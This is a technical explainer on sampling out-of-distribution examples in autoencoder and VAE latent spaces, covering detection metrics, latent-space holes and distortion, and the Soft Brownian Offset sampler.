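# Sampling out-of-distribution examples in the latent space of autoencoders, and the limits of the method

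## What is an out-of-distribution example, and why make one with an autoencoder?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) example is an input from a region where the distribution behind a model's training data has negligible probability. An in-distribution (ID) example comes from that distribution. For a program trained on handwritten digits, a new handwritten 7 is ID and a handwritten letter k is OOD. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways an input can be OOD. It may belong to a class absent from the training set, like a kangaroo in front of a self-driving car trained on city streets. It may be a familiar object with an unfamiliar feature, like a vehicle with a large bullbar. The weather and light may also change how everything looks.

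Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that differ from a model's training data. A detector learns to do this more easily from examples of what it should reject, but those are often scarce. An autoencoder can help generate them. It is a neural network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list. Running lists unlike those of the real data through the rebuilding half of the network produces synthetic outliers, which are artificial examples that stand in for OOD data. Developers can train a detector on them or use them to test how a finished model behaves on strange input.

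### A digit classifier and a letter

A classifier for ten digits ends in ten raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns the logit $f_k(x)$ for digit $k$ into a probability,

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{l} e^{f_l(x)}},$$

and the largest of the ten probabilities serves as the classifier's confidence. The ten always add up to 1, whatever the input, so no output means "none of these". The nearest substitute is a flat output, with about 0.1 on every digit.

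Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured how far a standard network is from that ideal. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, until it misread only 0.51% of new digits. Its mean confidence was 0.991 on new digits and 0.821 on handwritten letters from a companion collection, EMNIST. Some of its confidence on letters is reasonable, because a handwritten o or i can look exactly like a 0 or a 1. Grey-scale photographs of animals and vehicles don't have this ambiguity. The network's mean confidence on them was much lower, at 0.492, but its confidence on some of the photographs reached 0.996.

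Confidence can be used to detect unusual inputs by rejecting every input whose confidence falls below a threshold. Researchers evaluate such detectors mostly by two numbers, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose an input's unusualness score is 1 minus the confidence. Of 20 digits, 18 score 0.01 each, one scores 0.10 and a scrawled one scores 0.40, while four letters score 0.05, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60.

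AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) equals the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. Pairing each of the four letters with each of the 20 digits gives 80 pairs. The letters score higher than 18, 19, 19 and 20 digits respectively, for a total of 76 pairs, so the AUROC is 76/80, or 0.95. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

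FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. In the toy case, that threshold accepts 19 of the 20 digits, which means accepting every score up to 0.10. It also accepts one letter in four, so the FPR95 is 25%. Most papers report both AUROC and FPR95 because a detector can have a high AUROC, 0.95 in this case, and still accept a quarter of the OOD inputs.

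The digit network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.883 and an FPR95 of 37.4% on real letters. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) reports 0.936 and 28.0% for a different digit network. For both networks, a threshold that accepts 95% of the digits also accepts more than a quarter of the letters.

### The boundary that never closes

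Ordinary training teaches a classifier to tell digits apart, such as a 3 from an 8. The loss doesn't depend on how the classifier labels the parts of input space (the space of all possible images of that size) that contain no digits. The decision boundaries therefore run between the classes and continue outwards, dividing all of input space into ten regions. Vernekar and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters in a plane. Each cluster sits at the tip of an open wedge, and even points far out in the wedge get that cluster's label.

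Distance from the data does not lower the confidence either. Hein and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, on each of them. The outermost regions stretch to infinity. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Eventually $\alpha x$ stays inside a single region, where each logit has the form $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$. The class $k^*$ with the steepest slope pulls away from the rest, and its probability

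$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}e^{\alpha\langle v_l-v_{k^*},\,x\rangle+a_l-a_{k^*}}}$$

tends to 1, because every exponent in the sum goes to minus infinity. The proof needs an unbounded space, and pixel brightness has limits, so strictly it does not cover images. The practical gap is small. Scaling random noise by a median factor of 1.5 was enough to bring the digit network to 99.9% confidence. When the researchers forced the scaled images back into the valid brightness range, 98.7% of them still got more than 95%.

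Bigger networks have not removed the problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with several scores computed from the logits, and found an average FPR95 above 60%. They argue that training a classifier to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes an airplane from both. If an airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier will confidently label it a cat or a dog.

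### Training on outliers

The obvious remedy is to put outliers into the training set, and there are two common ways to use them. A developer can add an extra class, so that a digit classifier gets an eleventh output for "something else". Or the developer can keep the ten classes and change the loss so that outliers should produce a flat output. For $K$ classes this loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\Big].$$

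The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label $y$ a low probability. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is smallest when all $K$ probabilities equal $1/K$.

Shah (2026) tested both remedies in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* on photographs of apple leaves, sorted into four diseases and a healthy class. The training outliers were 1,600 unrelated pictures, and the hardest test was a set of flower photographs. With no outliers in training, the AUROC on flowers was 0.415, worse than guessing, and the FPR95 was 100%. The flat-output loss raised the AUROC to 0.826, but the FPR95 was still 84.7%. The extra class raised the AUROC to 0.999 and lowered the FPR95 to 0.1%. The comparison was not quite equal, because the extra-class model also used a separate yes-or-no output for each class, and that change alone, without outliers, raised the AUROC to 0.794. Most of the remaining gain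 probably comes from the outliers.

How well the gain generalizes to other outliers depends on which outliers the developer picks for training. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than anything in the extra class.

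One source of OOD examples is a large and varied collection of real images. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) used outliers from 80 million small web images to raise the average AUROC of a classifier of everyday photographs from 0.893 to 0.978. They also found that real, diverse outliers worked better than synthetic ones, so anyone who has such a collection for their own kind of data has good reason to start with it.

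Many people do not have a set of outliers to train on. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of machine sounds, where recordings of healthy machines are plentiful but usable outliers may be scarce. Unrelated data do not always help either. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random natural images, which look very different from faint product flaws, were poor training outliers for a dataset of photographs of manufacturing defects.

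### Why random pixels do not do the job

If outliers are hard to collect, a developer can make them, most simply by filling an image with random pixels. Hein and colleagues tried this with the digit network, using smoothed noise for half of every training batch. Mean confidence on new noise fell from 0.463 to 0.100, the ideal value for ten classes. On letters, it fell only from 0.821 to 0.787, and the FPR95 fell from 37.4% to 35.8%. The FPR95 fell further, from 12.1% to 2.7%, on pictures of clothing, which look much less like digits. When Hendrycks and colleagues distorted images with noise to use as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD examples no better than before.

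A randomly drawn image will practically never resemble a letter, or anything else that a digit classifier might plausibly confuse with a digit, largely because there are so many possible images. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, there would be about $10^{236}$ images, almost all of which look like static.

Outliers near the data seem to be more useful for training than outliers scattered everywhere. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, showed this with two classes of points inside a square 100 units wide, using the flat-output loss. The classifier stayed overconfident around the data when they spread 100 outliers over the whole square. When they confined the 100 outliers to a central square 40 units wide, the classifier was confident only where the data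 lay. They hoped that flat output near the data would spread outwards by itself.

In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) tested that hope more severely on a similar pair of classes. They placed the outliers close around the data and examined the whole square. Under the flat-output loss, many distant points again got confident labels. Adding an extra class removed those labels, although they could not prove that it always will. Nearby outliers therefore work better with an extra class than with the flat-output loss, at least in two dimensions.

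Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network to produce nearby outliers for images. In such a network, a generator learns to make examples and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. In *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, Sricharan and Srivastava (2018) later trained the generator to make out-of-distribution examples that the classifier labels with confidence. Vernekar and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' generator on simple three-dimensional data and found that its samples lay close to the edge of the data but left much of that edge uncovered.

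### What an autoencoder adds

Autoencoders rely on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that real data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Handwritten digits, for example, vary in slant, stroke width, roundness and a few other ways, so describing them should take far fewer numbers than the 784 pixel values in each image.

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder $h$ turns an input $x$ into a latent code $z=h(x)$, a short vector, and the decoder $g$ turns the code back into an input. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, commonly the average of

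$$\lVert x-g(h(x))\rVert^2$$

over the training data. The narrow layer in the middle, the bottleneck, makes plain copying impossible. The network can keep the loss low only by using regularities that the data share. The space of all possible codes is the latent space.

In *Out-of-distribution Detection and Generation using Soft Brownian Offset Sampling and Autoencoders*, Möller, Botache and colleagues (2021) compressed the paths of cyclists at a road junction in this way. Each path covers five seconds and is recorded as 250 positions with two coordinates each, or 500 numbers in total. The encoder passes these through a layer of 50 units to a code of 2 numbers, and the decoder mirrors it. For artificial time series they used codes of 20 numbers, and Vernekar and colleagues used codes of 8 for MNIST. All of these networks were variational autoencoders, a type that also shapes how the codes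 are distributed.

If each number in a code can take ten values, a code of length 2 has 100 combinations, a code of length 8 has $10^8$, and a code of length 20 has $10^{20}$, which is too many to try. Even at length 20, a random change to the code is much more useful than a random change to the pixels. The decoder has only learned to rebuild digits, so its output for an unfamiliar code tends to keep the strokes and the dark background, but in an arrangement that no digit has.

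The method then runs in five steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on ID data alone.
2. Encode the training examples, which gives a cloud of latent codes.
3. Move codes out of the cloud, or draw new ones where the cloud is thin. Soft Brownian Offset, the sampler of Möller's team, does this by random steps.
4. Decode the new codes into input space.
5. Train a detector on the ID data together with the decoded outliers, or run the outliers through a finished model to test it.

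Starting from the codes of real examples also improves coverage, because the outliers then start from every part of the data, regardless of which regions a generator tends to produce. The cyclist paths are an example of the testing use in step 5. Möller and colleagues wanted unusual but believable paths to test software that predicts where a cyclist will go. *Learning to Explore* (2026) applies the same recipe to graphs (networks of nodes and links), using a sampler trained by reinforcement learning to find sparsely populated parts of the latent space.

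Step 3 has to produce an outlier that is close to the data but still outside them. If the code of a 7 is moved too little, the decoder returns another 7, which the detector then learns to reject. If it is moved too far, the result may be a smear that the classifier would have flagged anyway, since the plain digit network of Hein and colleagues already separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.998. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), which works with a classifier's internal features, sets the same two limits, because outliers too near the real data are inseparable from them and obvious ones are too easy to be useful in training. The right distance varies with the dataset, and the user has to choose it, usually without any real OOD examples to check it against.

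## Why is the latent space of a variational autoencoder thought suitable for sampling outliers?

Choosing that distance would be easier if latent steps of equal length always changed the decoded output by about the same amount. One reason to use a variational autoencoder (VAE) is the hope that its latent space has some of this regularity. Möller and colleagues call that space relatively "smooth" and therefore attractive for out-of-distribution (OOD) sampling, although their samplers also work with codes from any other autoencoder. "Smooth" can refer to several different properties, and VAE training provides only some of them.

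### A cloud of codes for every input

A plain autoencoder maps each input $x$ to a single code. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, and its encoder maps $x$ to a Gaussian distribution instead. For every latent dimension $j$ the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$. Training then draws a random code

$$z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\odot\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

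where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the decoder $g$ has to rebuild $x$ from this noisy code. With the usual Gaussian decoder of fixed variance 1, the loss for one input is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\lVert x-g(\mu+\sigma\odot\varepsilon)\rVert^2+\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\big).$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, averaged over the noise. Kingma and Welling found that one random draw per input was enough if they trained on batches of about 100 inputs. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoded distribution is from a fixed prior. The prior is normally a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension.

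The divergence is zero when the encoded distribution equals the prior. In one dimension, a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a divergence of 2, and a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 1.81. The term therefore penalises encoded distributions that are centred far from the origin or are much narrower than the prior.

In *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) describe a VAE as an ordinary autoencoder with noise added to the decoder's input. Without the divergence, the encoder could make this noise negligible by shrinking every $\sigma_j$ to nearly zero or by pushing the means very far apart. The divergence keeps the noise large enough, relative to the spread of the codes, to have an effect.

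### Why neighbouring codes decode alike

A short calculation shows what the noise does. Let $J$ be the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every latent number, and let $J_j$ be its column for latent dimension $j$. If the decoder is roughly linear across one cloud, then $g(\mu+\sigma\odot\varepsilon)\approx g(\mu)+J(\sigma\odot\varepsilon)$. The noise has mean zero, so the cross terms vanish on average and the reconstruction loss becomes

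$$\tfrac12\lVert x-g(\mu)\rVert^2+\tfrac12\sum_j\sigma_j^2\lVert J_j\rVert^2.$$

The extra sum is a penalty on steepness. The decoder can lower it by changing its output more slowly around $\mu$, and the encoder can lower it by narrowing the cloud, at a price in divergence. For a given decoder, the cheapest width is

$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{1}{1+\lVert J_j\rVert^2}.$$

The cloud is narrow in directions where the decoder is steep. In a direction that the decoder ignores, $\sigma_j=1$, the same as the prior.

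A plain autoencoder has no such penalty. Its loss depends only on the decoder's output at the codes of the training examples, so two decoders that agree at those codes have the same loss, even if they differ between them. The arrangement of the codes is also arbitrary, because shuffling them leaves the loss unchanged if the decoder can undo the shuffle.

In practice, plain autoencoders work better than this argument suggests. Ghosh and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder and a VAE with the same architecture on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and CelebA (photographs of faces). They decoded the midpoint between the codes of two test images and scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained classifier's features for generated and real images. Lower is better. The plain autoencoder beat the VAE on digits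 (17.1 against 18.2) and CIFAR-10 (61.6 against 88.6), but lost on faces (50.9 against 44.5). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that neural networks are surprisingly smooth by design. Part of the plain autoencoder's lead on CIFAR-10 probably comes from sharper decoding rather than a better-organised latent space.

An outlier sampler deliberately picks points outside the data, not midpoints between data points. The noise penalty acts only within two or three standard deviations of a training code. Beyond that, the loss does not constrain the VAE's decoder either. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), who studied the geometry of these decoders in *Latent Space Oddity*, do not expect useful extrapolation far from the data.

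### Four meanings of "smooth"

A smooth latent space can mean any of the following:

- The decoder is continuous, so a small enough change in the code makes only a small change in the output.
- The codes lie packed together without gaps.
- The cloud of all codes has a known overall shape.
- Latent distances match input distances, so equal steps change the output equally.

A decoder is continuous because of its architecture. It alternates linear maps with activation functions, so its smoothness depends only on the activation functions, as Arvanitidis and colleagues point out. ReLU units leave kinks in the function, while tanh units make it smooth. A plain autoencoder with the same architecture is just as continuous. Continuity alone is a weak guarantee, because a continuous decoder may still turn a 3 into an 8 within a tiny step. The noise in a VAE's latent codes limits how sharply the decoder's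 output can change near the encoded data.

The divergence pulls every cloud towards the same Gaussian, which encourages the clouds to pack together in a known shape. This shape gives the user a scale for deciding how far out to sample. The simplest sampler of Möller and colleagues draws codes at a chosen radius around the origin, which makes sense only if the data's codes form a roughly Gaussian ball. For their 20-dimensional time-series codes, they set the radius to 9, about twice the typical radius of a standard Gaussian in that many dimensions ($\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$). In a plain autoencoder, a radius of 9 might lie deep inside the data's codes or far outside them.

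Nothing in the objective asks for latent distances to match input distances, and packing the codes tightly can even work against it.

### Gaps under the prior

The divergence acts on one input at a time, but packing is a property of all the clouds together. Their average over the $N$ training inputs is the aggregate posterior,

$$q(z)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N q(z\mid x_i),$$

where $q(z\mid x_i)$ is the cloud for input $x_i$. If every cloud equalled the prior $p(z)$, the average would match it perfectly, but the codes would then carry no information about the inputs. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) makes the conflict visible by rewriting the average divergence in terms of the aggregate posterior:

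$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x_i)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)+I(x;z).$$

The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information a code contains about its input, and it must be large for good reconstruction. In the ideal case, the codes for each input form a small, distinct cloud, and the clouds together fill the whole Gaussian prior. The mismatch $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\Vert p(z))$ is then zero while $I(x;z)$ stays high.

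Trained models usually fall short of this ideal. They leave holes, regions where the prior has high density but the aggregate posterior has very low density. The decoder almost never receives codes from these regions in training. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) calls the mismatch between the two distributions a primary issue with VAEs.

Holes can exist even when the divergence is low. Sinha, Meng and colleagues (2021) proved this in *D2C* with a one-dimensional construction. They divide a standard Gaussian into many thin slices of equal probability and keep every other slice, doubling its density. The resulting distribution has a divergence of at most $\log 2\approx0.69$ from the original Gaussian, yet its holes cover about half of the prior's probability. Thinner slices also make the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution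 into the other, arbitrarily small. Encoders don't necessarily produce this pattern, so the proof shows a weakness of the measure but doesn't establish how large the holes in real models are.

Experiments suggest that the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior is considerable, even in a Wasserstein autoencoder, which penalises it directly. Ghosh and colleagues trained one on MNIST and got an FID of 20.4 when they drew codes from the prior. With the same decoder, drawing codes from a mixture of ten Gaussians fitted to the actual codes reduced the FID to 9.4.

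Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for the standard VAE in *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*. They train the VAE as usual, then fit a flexible distribution to its aggregate posterior. Sampling from that distribution instead of the Gaussian prior lowered the FID from 19.3 to 9.2 on MNIST, from 48.7 to 39.0 on CelebA and from 108.6 to 77.2 on CIFAR-10. Much of the poor quality of VAE samples therefore comes from decoding latent codes unlike those the decoder was trained on.

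Holes in the latent space are a defect for generating realistic images, but they may be useful for sampling outliers, because they offer unfamiliar codes in the middle of the data as well as around the outside. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) describes a VAE that was trained only on handwritten 0s and 1s, with codes on the surface of a sphere, and left a hole between the two digits. When the researchers encoded 9s, the codes landed densely in that hole. This does not mean that codes from the hole decode to 9s, since the decoder was trained only on 0s and 1s.

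A sampler that uses only the radius misses the holes, and it relies on the codes being Gaussian, which they may not be. Soft Brownian Offset measures distance to the encoded training data, so it is less affected when the codes don't match the prior.

### Equal steps, unequal changes

Any sampler that uses latent distance still depends on what a step of a given length does to the output. For a small step $\delta$, the decoder moves from $g(z)$ to approximately $g(z)+J\delta$. The squared length of the change is therefore

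$$\lVert g(z+\delta)-g(z)\rVert^2\approx(J\delta)^\top(J\delta)=\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta.$$

The matrix $J^\top J$ determines how much a small latent step changes the output. Equal steps change the output by equal amounts everywhere only if $J^\top J=c^2I$ for one constant $c$ over the whole latent space.

Take a toy decoder with two latent numbers and three outputs, $g(z_1,z_2)=(z_1,\,z_2,\,z_1^2)$. Its Jacobian and the resulting matrix are

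$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\2z_1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}1+4z_1^2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the origin, a step of 0.1 in any direction changes the output by about 0.1. At $(2,0)$, a step of 0.1 along $z_2$ also changes it by 0.1, but the same step along $z_1$ changes it by about $0.1\times\sqrt{17}\approx0.41$. Both points lie within two standard deviations of the prior's centre. A sampler that moves codes by a fixed distance would produce outliers about four times as different from the original output when moving along $z_1$ from $(2,0)$ as when moving from the origin.

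The widths of the clouds correct for some of this. By the formula for the best width, an encoder matched to this decoder would give the code $(2,0)$ a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{18}\approx0.24$ along $z_1$ and $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ along $z_2$. A step of one standard deviation then changes the output by 0.97 along $z_1$ and 0.71 along $z_2$, whereas a step of length 1 would change it by about 4.1 and 1. *A Geometric Perspective on Variational Autoencoders* (2022) develops this idea and uses the inverse of each cloud's covariance matrix as a local measure of distance. The correction is reliable only near the training codes, because the encoder has learned suitable widths only for inputs like those in the training set.

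The distortion affects clustering on real data. Arvanitidis and colleagues trained VAEs on three sets of MNIST digits and clustered the codes, first by straight-line distance and then by distance along the surface that the decoder traces out in input space. The F-measure, a score for how well the clusters match the true digits, rose from 77.6% to 94.3% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 77.8% to 89.5% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 64.9% to 81.1% for 5, 6 and 9. Not all of the gain comes from correcting the distortion, because their surface distance also includes a term for the decoder's uncertainty. They designed this uncertainty to grow away from the data, so the shortest paths avoid empty regions.

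They attribute the weakness of straight-line distance to the packing of all the codes into one Gaussian ball, which leaves little visible structure to separate the digits. Packing also gives each group space in proportion to its frequency. If the aggregate posterior matches the prior, a group that makes up half of the data fills half of the prior's probability, however much or little its members differ.

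In *Learning Flat Latent Manifolds with VAEs*, Chen, Klushyn and colleagues (2020) saw this kind of distortion when they encoded recordings of people walking, jogging, balancing, punching and kicking. Walking took up a larger area of the latent space than jogging, which involves larger movements but had fewer examples. Their VAE used a learned prior instead of a fixed Gaussian, so the number of examples may not fully explain the difference.

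To correct the distances, Chen and colleagues added the penalty $\lVert J^\top J-c^2I\rVert^2$ to the loss. Without the penalty, a straight line between two codes in latent space decoded to a path that was on average 23% longer than the decoded shortest path for the movement data and 13% longer for MNIST. With the penalty, the excess fell to 2% and 1%. They had to apply the penalty at points between pairs of codes and slightly beyond them, as well as at the codes themselves. Without those extra points, the space between the different movements stayed distorted. Outlier samplers work in such empty regions, so training has to cover these regions explicitly if the distances there are to be reliable.

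*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017), however, reports surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on faces and on photographs of house numbers, so straight lines in the latent space were close to the shortest paths. This helps interpolation, but steps of equal length can still change the output by different amounts. For example, a linear decoder that triples the first latent number and leaves the second unchanged has no curvature, yet a step in the first direction changes the output three times as much as an equal step in the second.

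The distance between two images is a rough guide to how different they look. *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) notes that images may need a less obvious measure than the difference between their pixels. For instance, shifting a digit sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values but leaves the digit the same. Researchers are also still studying how these Jacobian measures behave on unfamiliar codes. *Geometric Decoupling* (2026) describes this as an open question for latent diffusion models, which generate images through an autoencoder's latent space.

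### How different can a nearby outlier look?

Limited steepness makes decoded outliers more believable, but it also restricts how strange they can be. Let $L$ be the decoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it stretches any distance. Take a training example $x$ with code $z$, and move the code by a distance $r$ to $z'$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert g(z')-x\rVert\le L\,r+\lVert g(z)-x\rVert.$$

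If the decoder has Lipschitz constant $L$, a latent step of length $r$ from the encoding of a real example $x$ produces an outlier that differs from $x$ by at most $Lr$ plus the reconstruction error. Suppose $L=2$ and the reconstruction error is 1. A step of 1.5 then gives an image at most 4 units from $x$. If the OOD inputs that matter lie 10 units from every training example, no step shorter than 4.5 can reach them.

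The bound limits how much the image can change but does not guarantee any change, so a step along a dimension that the decoder ignores returns the same image. Because the bound is the product $Lr$, a latent distance means little without $L$. Multiplying every code by ten and adjusting the decoder to match divides $L$ by ten and leaves the images unchanged. The VAE's prior removes most of this freedom to rescale by fixing the scale of the codes.

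A developer can also control $L$ without a VAE. If the activation functions don't stretch distances, $L$ is at most the product of the largest singular values of the decoder's weight matrices (a matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector). Ghosh and colleagues tried dividing each matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, which keeps the product near 1. They also tried penalising the size of the Jacobian and penalising large weights.

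### Why the output is blurred

The noise that smooths the decoder also blurs its output. Where two clouds overlap, the decoder receives the same code for two different images and can return only one answer. The answer with the lowest expected squared error is the weighted average

$$g^*(z)=\frac{\sum_i q(z\mid x_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i q(z\mid x_i)}.$$

If two training images are equally likely to have produced a code, and a pixel is black in one and white in the other, the best output for that pixel is grey. Sharp edges in slightly different places average into soft ones. This blurring is likely to affect outliers sampled between clusters, where no single training image dominates the average.

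*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) gives a more general explanation. Training a VAE amounts to minimising a divergence from the data to the model. That divergence becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that occurs in the data, but increases only slightly if the model assigns probability to things that never occur. A model that cannot fit the data exactly therefore learns a distribution wider than that of the data. More flexible encoders and decoders reduce this problem.

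A stronger prior term widens the clouds and makes the blur worse. If one multiplies the divergence by a weight $\beta$, the cheapest width for a fixed decoder becomes

$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lVert J_j\rVert^2}.$$

In the steep direction of the toy decoder, where $\lVert J_j\rVert^2=17$, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 widens the cloud from 0.24 to 0.61, so neighbouring clouds overlap more. Lowering $\beta$ sharpens the output but weakens the pressure towards the prior, which makes the model more like a plain autoencoder.

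An extremely strong prior term leads to posterior collapse, where the clouds equal the prior and the decoder ignores the code. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* explains that this can happen even at the normal weight, because the codes give the decoder little useful information early in training, so the model can improve its objective more easily by matching the prior. Two remedies are to raise the weight slowly from 0 to 1 during training, or to stop rewarding reductions in divergence below a set minimum so that the codes keep some information.

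The size of the code also affects how much detail a VAE can rebuild. In *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) studied VAEs with several levels of codes. When they shrank the levels from 202 numbers to 20 and then 2, images of CIFAR-10 objects rebuilt from the top level lost nearly all recognisable content. Giving the upper levels a larger share of the same total brought detail back.

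The noise degrades reconstructions more on some datasets than on others. Ghosh and colleagues measured the FID of reconstructed test images, where lower is better. This involves no sampling from the prior, so the holes don't affect it. The VAE scored 57.9 on CIFAR-10 against 30.5 for the plain autoencoder, and 18.3 against 13.0 on MNIST. On faces the scores were similar, at 39.1 and 40.8. Blur matters for outlier training because a detector might learn to reject soft edges instead of unfamiliar content. Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022) chose a plain autoencoder for their outlier generator, *UQGAN*, because its reconstructions looked better.

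The regularised autoencoders of Ghosh and colleagues combine sharper output with a controlled decoder. They replace the VAE's noise with a penalty on the size of the codes and one of the limits on the decoder. With codes drawn from a mixture of ten Gaussians fitted after training, the best of them reached an FID of 8.7 on MNIST, 74.2 on CIFAR-10 and 41.0 on CelebA, compared with 17.7, 103.8 and 45.5 for the VAE with the same kind of mixture. In a search of a molecule generator's latent space for compounds with a desired property, 72% of the decoded molecules were valid, compared with 28% for the VAE version.

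These tests measured realistic samples, not outliers, but they weaken the case for using a VAE by default, particularly when the sampler measures distance to the encoded data and does not need a Gaussian shape. A regularised autoencoder lacks the fixed scale of the VAE's prior, so the user has to use the spread of the codes to set the sampling distance.

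## How does Soft Brownian Offset sampling place points around the data?

Möller and colleagues propose three ways to sample latent codes away from the data. Gaussian Hyperspheric Offset (GHO) places outliers at a chosen distance from the centre of the codes. Hard Brownian Offset (HBO) moves a data point by random steps until it is at least a chosen distance from every data point. Soft Brownian Offset (SBO) uses the same random walk but may stop before the point reaches that distance. None requires class labels or a decoder, so they also work on other low-dimensional representations of data.

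### A shell around the centre

GHO builds each outlier from two random vectors with $D$ entries, where $D$ is the dimension of the latent space:

$$\gamma(\mu,\sigma)=\mu\,\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}+\sigma n,\qquad s,n\sim\mathcal N(0,I_D).$$

A standard Gaussian vector $s$ is equally likely to point in any direction, so dividing it by its length gives a random point on a sphere of radius 1. Multiplying by $\mu$ scales the sphere, and adding the noise $\sigma n$ spreads the points into a shell. If the codes form a round Gaussian ball, a large enough $\mu$ puts outliers outside the ball on every side.

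This fails on other data, such as two interlocking crescents, a common test shape from the software library scikit-learn. The upper crescent is the top half of a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and the lower one is the bottom half of a circle of the same size centred on (1, 0.5), so each has one tip inside the other. The centre of all the data, (0.5, 0.25), lies in the gap between the crescents, 0.44 from each.

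The data contains points at every distance from 0.44 to 1.52 from this centre, so any shell with a radius in that range cuts through the crescents and produces false outliers. A larger shell surrounds the data but puts no points in the gap between the crescents, while a smaller one fits in the gap but puts none outside the data. If the crescents are two classes, a classifier switches from one label to the other in the gap, so a detector needs examples from there too. *Soft Brownian Offset*, the documentation of the software package for these samplers, includes code that demonstrates the problem with a shell around the same crescents.

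### A walk away from the data

SBO and HBO avoid the problem by measuring distance to the nearest data point. Their name comes from Brownian motion, the random jitter of a small particle in a liquid. The user sets the threshold $d^-$, which is the distance the outlier should reach, and the offset $d^+$, which scales each step. To make one outlier, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick a data point at random, with equal probability for each, and call its position $y$. Set the current distance $d^*$ to 0.
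2. As long as $d^*<d^-$, repeat lines 3 to 5.
3. Take a random step: $y\leftarrow y+d^+\gamma(1,1)$.
4. Set $d^*$ to the distance from $y$ to the nearest data point.
5. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and leave the loop if $u<\rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability of stopping early.
6. Keep $y$ as an outlier.

HBO is the version without line 5. Because $d^*$ starts at 0, every walk takes at least one step.

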